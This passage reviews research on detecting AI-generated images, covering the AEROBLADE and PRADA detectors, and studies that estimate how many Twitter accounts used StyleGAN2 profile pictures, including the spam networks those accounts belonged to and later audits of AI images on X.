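The developers of HFI and RDD had an interest in showing AEROBLADE's weaknesses, so tests by researchers without a rival method are useful. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) rebuilt AEROBLADE and ran it on 800 photographs and 700 fakes from seven generators. Its best AUROC was 82.5%, and strong JPEG compression lowered that to 77.6%. They used a single autoencoder and the full LPIPS distance instead of the best layer, so the result does not contradict the original 0.992, but it does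 show how much small changes in setup can lower performance.

Resizing mattered most. When Zhou and Wang resized every image to a standard size, the AUROC rose from 52.8% to 91.1% for BigGAN, a GAN, but fell from 98.9% to 83.4% for Midjourney. With 100 fakes per generator, small differences between generators mean little, but these changes are large. Someone checking a picture of unknown origin would not know whether to resize it. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were not the easiest to detect, even though the test used an autoencoder from the same family.

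*DetectZoo* (2026), a broader comparison, confirms that AEROBLADE does not work on GAN images in general. The method correctly classified 84.6% of images in a collection from one early GAN and 71.0% in another, but only 45.8% to 51.8% in three others. It would therefore have been a poor choice for finding the StyleGAN2 faces in the Twitter study.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer found that people can evade training-free detectors that rely on reconstruction (*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, 2026).

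### Images built token by token

Autoregressive generators leave a different kind of evidence. They produce an image as a sequence of tokens, each representing a small piece of visual information, much as a language model produces text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it, and the program samples one from those probabilities. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels. Unlike a GAN or a diffusion model, such a generator can be used to compute the probability of a given image directly.

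Damm, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *PRADA*, used these probabilities for detection. They convert the suspect image into the model's tokens and read off the probability of each one twice, once with a description c of the image and once without. The logarithm of the ratio is

Δ(xₜ, c) = log p(xₜ | c, earlier tokens) − log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

If the description raises a token's probability from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. The ratios follow a different pattern in images the model itself made, but this pattern varies between models. The plain ratio reached an average AUROC of only 77.1% on models that generate from a category label and 70.4% on models that generate from text.

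PRADA therefore learns a separate scoring rule for each model. It adjusts the balance between the two probabilities and passes each token's result through a tiny neural network with 321 adjustable values. For models that build an image from coarse to fine, PRADA also learns how much weight to give each level of detail. Damm and colleagues fitted each rule on 250 real and 250 generated images. To check an image, they score it with every candidate model. If the highest score is above zero, they attribute the image to the model with that score. Otherwise, they treat it as real or of unknown origin.

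PRADA's average AUROC was 93.7% on the eight models that use category labels and 99.4% on the four that use text. Four of the six existing detectors in the comparison scored higher than PRADA on the category-label models, but only B-Free did so on the text models, with 99.8%. PRADA's advantage is that it also identifies an image's source, which it did correctly for 88.0% of images in the category-label test and 96.3% in the text test. An adapted version of AEROBLADE reached an AUROC of 82.0% on the category-label models and 94.4% on the text models, but it did well on some models and no better than chance on others.

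PRADA also needs a description of the image, but the original prompt is usually unknown. For the text-based models, Damm and colleagues therefore used a captioning program to write one, though a poor caption can weaken the result. With the true prompts, the AUROC rose to 99.99%. Compression and blur did little harm, but cropping and noise quickly lowered performance on the category-label models.

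The main obstacle to using PRADA more widely is that it can test only for models whose token probabilities the investigator can read, which excludes commercial generators whose probabilities are private. It also needs a few sample images from each model. Each check takes as much computation as generating an image and has to be repeated for every candidate model. Adding candidates may also cause more false alarms, because a photograph that scores too high for any one model counts as fake.

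## AI-generated profile pictures on Twitter

To count AI-generated profile pictures on Twitter, Ricker and colleagues built a detector for a single source, the StyleGAN2 faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, because detection works best when the investigator knows which generator to look for. They presented the results in October 2024 at RAID, a computer security symposium.

In late 2019, Facebook took down a network of more than 900 accounts, pages and groups that had spent over $9 million on advertisements promoting Donald Trump. The network used AI-generated profile pictures, possibly from the website, and investigators have since found such faces in many other deceptive accounts. A reverse image search can expose a stolen photograph, but not a newly generated face. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney took more time, skill or money to use at scale, so Ricker and colleagues expected StyleGAN2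 faces to be the most common kind of AI-generated face on Twitter. They did not test this, and their count does not cover diffusion images.

### Collecting and filtering the pictures

At the time, Twitter offered a live feed of a random 1% of all public tweets. From 7 to 15 March 2023, the researchers downloaded the profile picture of everyone whose tweets appeared in it, except those with Twitter's default picture. This gave them 14,989,385 pictures.

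A filter then kept only pictures in which a face-finding program located a face whose eyes were at least 0.1 apart, on a scale where the picture is 1 wide and 1 high. This saved computation and removed logos and similar images, which a detector trained only on faces might misclassify. All 1,000 generated faces in a test passed the filter. In a random sample of 1,000 Twitter pictures, the program missed about 7.5% of those with a human face, mostly because the face was very small, covered or partly outside the frame. The filter removed 8,535,322 pictures (56.94%) from the full collection, leaving about 6.45 million.

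### Why a ready-made detector was not enough

Twitter processes every profile picture on upload and usually shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels. To measure how this affects existing detectors, Ricker and colleagues automatically uploaded 10,000 faces from the website and 10,000 real portraits as profile pictures, then downloaded them again. The real portraits came from FFHQ, the photo collection used to train StyleGAN2 to generate faces.

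The version of Gragnaniello2021 trained on StyleGAN2 had an AUROC of 100% on the original files and 92.5% on the processed ones. Wang2020 fell from 94.7% to 72.8%, and the CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues from 83.0% to 64.1%.

The researchers therefore trained the Wang2020 network on the processed pictures. They also added profile pictures from the most-followed accounts in their collection, assuming that such well-known users rarely have generated faces. The new detector reached an AUROC of 99.98%, and 99.97% on pictures that the upload program had first zoomed into, as a user might. The same network trained on files that had never passed through Twitter reached 99.71%. Ricker and colleagues pointed out that even this small gap can mean many more false alarms in a collection of this size.

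### Setting the threshold

A 1% false alarm rate would have made the count useless. The detector would have flagged about 64,500 real pictures among the 6.45 million left after the face filter. Even if it had also caught all of roughly 7,700 fakes, almost nine in ten flagged pictures would have been real.

To find a stricter threshold, the researchers took a random tenth of the collection, ranked the pictures by score and hand-labelled the top 1,000 that passed the face filter. They used one tool to check whether the eyes, ears, nose and mouth were in the positions typical of StyleGAN2 faces, and another, called GAN inversion, to search for the input from which StyleGAN2 would produce the closest copy of the picture. StyleGAN2 can rebuild its own faces almost perfectly, but its copies of photographs tend to have blurred features and the wrong background. In a trial with known answers, an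 annotator using inversion labelled 99 of 100 pictures correctly.

They labelled 725 of the 1,000 pictures as fake, 185 as real and 90 as unsure. They used half of the 910 clear cases to choose the threshold that best balanced missed fakes against false alarms, a score of 0.9899 out of 1. On the other half, the detector had a false discovery rate of 1.4% and a false negative rate of 3.03%.

With this threshold, the detector flagged 7,723 accounts, or 0.052% of the full collection (about one in 1,900). At a false discovery rate of 1.4%, about 110 of the flagged pictures are real, or one false alarm per 60,000 filtered pictures.

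A second test found a similar false negative rate. The detector missed 39 (2.75%) of the 1,420 generated profile pictures that Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) had gathered for *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*. However, 1,066 of these pictures came from a single coordinated group of accounts, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

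The false discovery rate is less certain because it leaves out the 90 unclear cases. The labelled tenth should contain about 770 of the 7,723 flagged pictures, but the clear cases account for only about 715, so the detector probably flagged about 55 of the unclear ones. Most of the unclear cases resembled faces from the website. Even if all 55 were real, the false discovery rate would be 8 or 9%, and about 7,000 fakes would remain.

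### A second estimate and a dispute over method

Yang, Singh and Menczer also made their own estimate, from 254,275 users who tweeted on 1 June 2023. They relied on the fact that StyleGAN faces always have their eyes in nearly the same place. For each picture with exactly one face, they calculated how far the eyes were from those positions:

G = (‖L − L_GAN‖ + ‖R − R_GAN‖) / (2√2)

L and R are the positions of the left and right eye, with the picture's width and height again scaled to 1. L_GAN and R_GAN are the usual eye positions in GAN faces. Dividing by 2√2 keeps the result between 0 and 1. The 1,181 pictures with a value below 0.02 became candidates.

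Two of the researchers then inspected every candidate. Both rated 54 pictures as highly likely to be generated and 113 as at least likely. These two counts give the range of 0.021% to 0.044%, which Yang and colleagues called a lower bound. At those rates, roughly 8,500 to 18,000 of the 40 million users who tweeted on one day in September 2022 would have had generated profile pictures.

Ricker and colleagues criticised the eye-position method because most of its candidates are false, since real faces can have their eyes in the same place as generated ones. They put the share of false candidates at 85.86%, and the published counts of 113 confirmed pictures among 1,181 candidates give about 90%. They estimated that the method would produce 73,000 candidates for people to check in their own collection. Their second criticism was that the method fails when someone crops or zooms the picture. It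 missed 440 of the pictures that their detector had flagged, 303 of which they considered, on inspection, definitely or very likely generated.

The false candidates mainly affected the amount of work, not the accuracy of the estimate, because the annotators removed them before Yang and colleagues calculated the range. The cropped pictures do affect the estimate, but they make up less than 6% of the total (440 of 7,723), too few to explain the difference between 0.044% and 0.052%. Ricker and colleagues also pointed out that they had excluded accounts with the default picture, which raises their percentage. Chance could explain the rest, since with only 113 confirmed pictures, the 95% margin around the upper estimate runs from about 0.036% to 0.053%. The two teams used different methods and samples but reached figures of the same order of magnitude, which is good evidence that StyleGAN2 faces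 were rare among active accounts in the first half of 2023.

### The accounts behind the faces

The accounts with fake images differed clearly from the rest of the collection. Ricker and colleagues compared the share of these accounts that had been suspended with the share in an equally large random sample of other accounts.

| | Fake-image accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of followers | 60 | 165 |
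| Median number of accounts followed | 21 | 262 |
| Median number of tweets | 112 | 3,450 |
| Created in 2023 | 52.38% | 6.22% |
| Suspended nine months after collection | 52.07% | 5.01% |

Most fake-image accounts posted little, but 503 averaged more than 50 tweets a day. The high suspension rate suggests that many accounts broke Twitter's rules, although it doesn't show that their pictures contributed to the suspensions.

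About a quarter of the fake-image accounts (1,996) had exactly 106 followers, which turned out to be a shared feature of accounts in one spam network. Ricker and colleagues found the network by analysing 111,165 tweets that the fake-image accounts had posted in 2023. A language model turned each tweet into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program grouped tweets with similar lists.

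Nearly half of the English tweets from accounts that had since disappeared followed the same pattern. Each mentioned another user, then gave a nonsensical string of English words, a Chinese hashtag meaning "This is really useful" and a link. All but three of the 1,579 accounts that posted them were created between 16 and 20 February 2023, about three weeks before the data collection. Their usernames combined German-sounding names, and two thirds had the same Arabic display name, which advertised a discount code for two online shops. Although the website supplies unlimited new faces for free, 99% of these accounts used the same picture as at least one other fake-image account. The links no longer worked, so the researchers could only guess that they had led to shops or malicious sites.

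A group of Arabic tweets about books and authors, posted by 1,806 accounts, had the same hashtag, kind of link and creation dates. Adding the English and Arabic counts could count some accounts twice, because one account can post in both languages. The overlap is probably large, since only 1,996 fake-image accounts in total had 106 followers.

Without this network's 1,996 accounts, the share of fake-image accounts would fall to about 0.038%, within the range that Yang and colleagues found. Data collected a month earlier would have included none of the accounts from those five days in February.

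Another cluster of 932 Turkish accounts, since suspended or deactivated, almost exclusively promoted pornography and escort services. Their tweets differed mainly in the city they named. About 86% of the accounts appeared within a single month, and 47% used a duplicated picture.

English-language accounts that were still active after nine months often promoted cryptocurrencies, prize draws and pornography. Some also argued about the war in Ukraine, elections and COVID-19 vaccines, topics the researchers did not find among the English-language accounts that had disappeared.

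In February and March 2024, two annotators visited 1,000 randomly chosen fake-image accounts that still existed and sorted them by their latest tweets. Politics was the main subject for 36.1% and finance, mostly cryptocurrency, for 33.1%. Another 5.1% promoted websites or products, and 4.3% posted sexual content or advertised escorts. The remaining 21.4% covered other subjects or had no tweets.

The 36.1% share for politics applies only to the accounts that remained after Twitter had suspended more than half of the 7,723. The large spam networks were mostly gone by then, so politics probably made up a larger share of the remaining accounts than of the original group. The remaining political accounts make up at most about 17% of the original group, and nobody classified the missing accounts in the same way.

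In Ruhr University Bochum's *How common are fake profile pictures on Twitter*, Ricker said that many of the accounts were fake profiles spreading political propaganda and conspiracy theories, among other things. The sample doesn't show how many did so, because the politics category included any account that discussed politics, whether or not its posts were false or coordinated.

A real person may use a generated picture to stay anonymous, and a fake account can use a stolen photograph or a cartoon, so the profile picture alone is not enough to tell whether an account is fake. Ricker and colleagues therefore recommended using it as one additional signal in systems that detect fake accounts from their behaviour and connections.

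The sample also covers only accounts that posted during the collection period, and it favours those that posted often. Over nine days, an account with one tweet a day had about a 9% chance of appearing in a 1% sample, while one with 50 a day was almost certain to appear. Accounts that only followed others or sent private messages could not appear, even though a convincing face may be just as useful to them.

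### Measurements since 2023

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of deceptive practices online, still cites these two estimates for generated profile pictures on Twitter. More recent studies have mostly examined images in posts, where diffusion models matter more.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. They asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, whether each of about 2.5 million images was AI-generated. It gave a usable answer for 90.5% of them, and about 12% of the images counted as AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared such images shared 80% of them.

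The 12% figure is much less certain than the Twitter figure. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on equal numbers of real and generated images. It scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of about 4%. At that rate, nearly 30% of the images flagged in the election posts would be real. The real images in the test also came from a general web collection and may be easier to judge than political pictures on X.

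Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied image posts on X using Community Notes, the system through which users add corrections to misleading posts. Of 66,135 post-note pairs dating up to January 2026, 16.3% involved AI-generated images and 60.2% involved real images with misleading captions. AI-generated images made up a larger share of the posts with the most interactions than of the full set. These percentages apply only to posts that somebody had challenged. Keyword searches and an AI model assigned the categories, which matched hand labels for 91% of the AI-generated images checked.

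For the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues searched X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in late August 2026 for terms connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for terms about AI. Annotators examined 400 posts found with the risk terms and identified 43 (11%) as deepfakes. The platforms had put an AI label on only 14 of the 43.

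Counting a platform's own labels would therefore be a poor substitute for detection. On X, 1% of the posts found with risk terms and 5% of all the posts collected had a label. X labelled 7 of the 17 AI-generated files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded, although 15 contained machine-readable signs of their origin.

These percentages are not comparable with 0.052% because they describe posts on selected subjects, not a random sample of accounts. A random sample is now hard to get because Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Ricker and colleagues said the restrictions prevented them from repeating their study.

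The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from large platforms. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the research interfaces severely restrict the information about each post and leave out AI labels, so they collected posts with automated browsers. Chrysidis and colleagues started from the Community Notes files that X publishes and retrieved the posts with a software library, which could not recover deleted posts or those from suspended accounts. Missing these posts would be a serious gap for research on profile pictures, because Twitter suspended more than half of the fake-image accounts within nine months.

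Ricker and colleagues suggested that platforms flag generated images, developers build watermarks into generators and the public learn more about such pictures. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested labels on simulated news posts with 1,354 participants. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.
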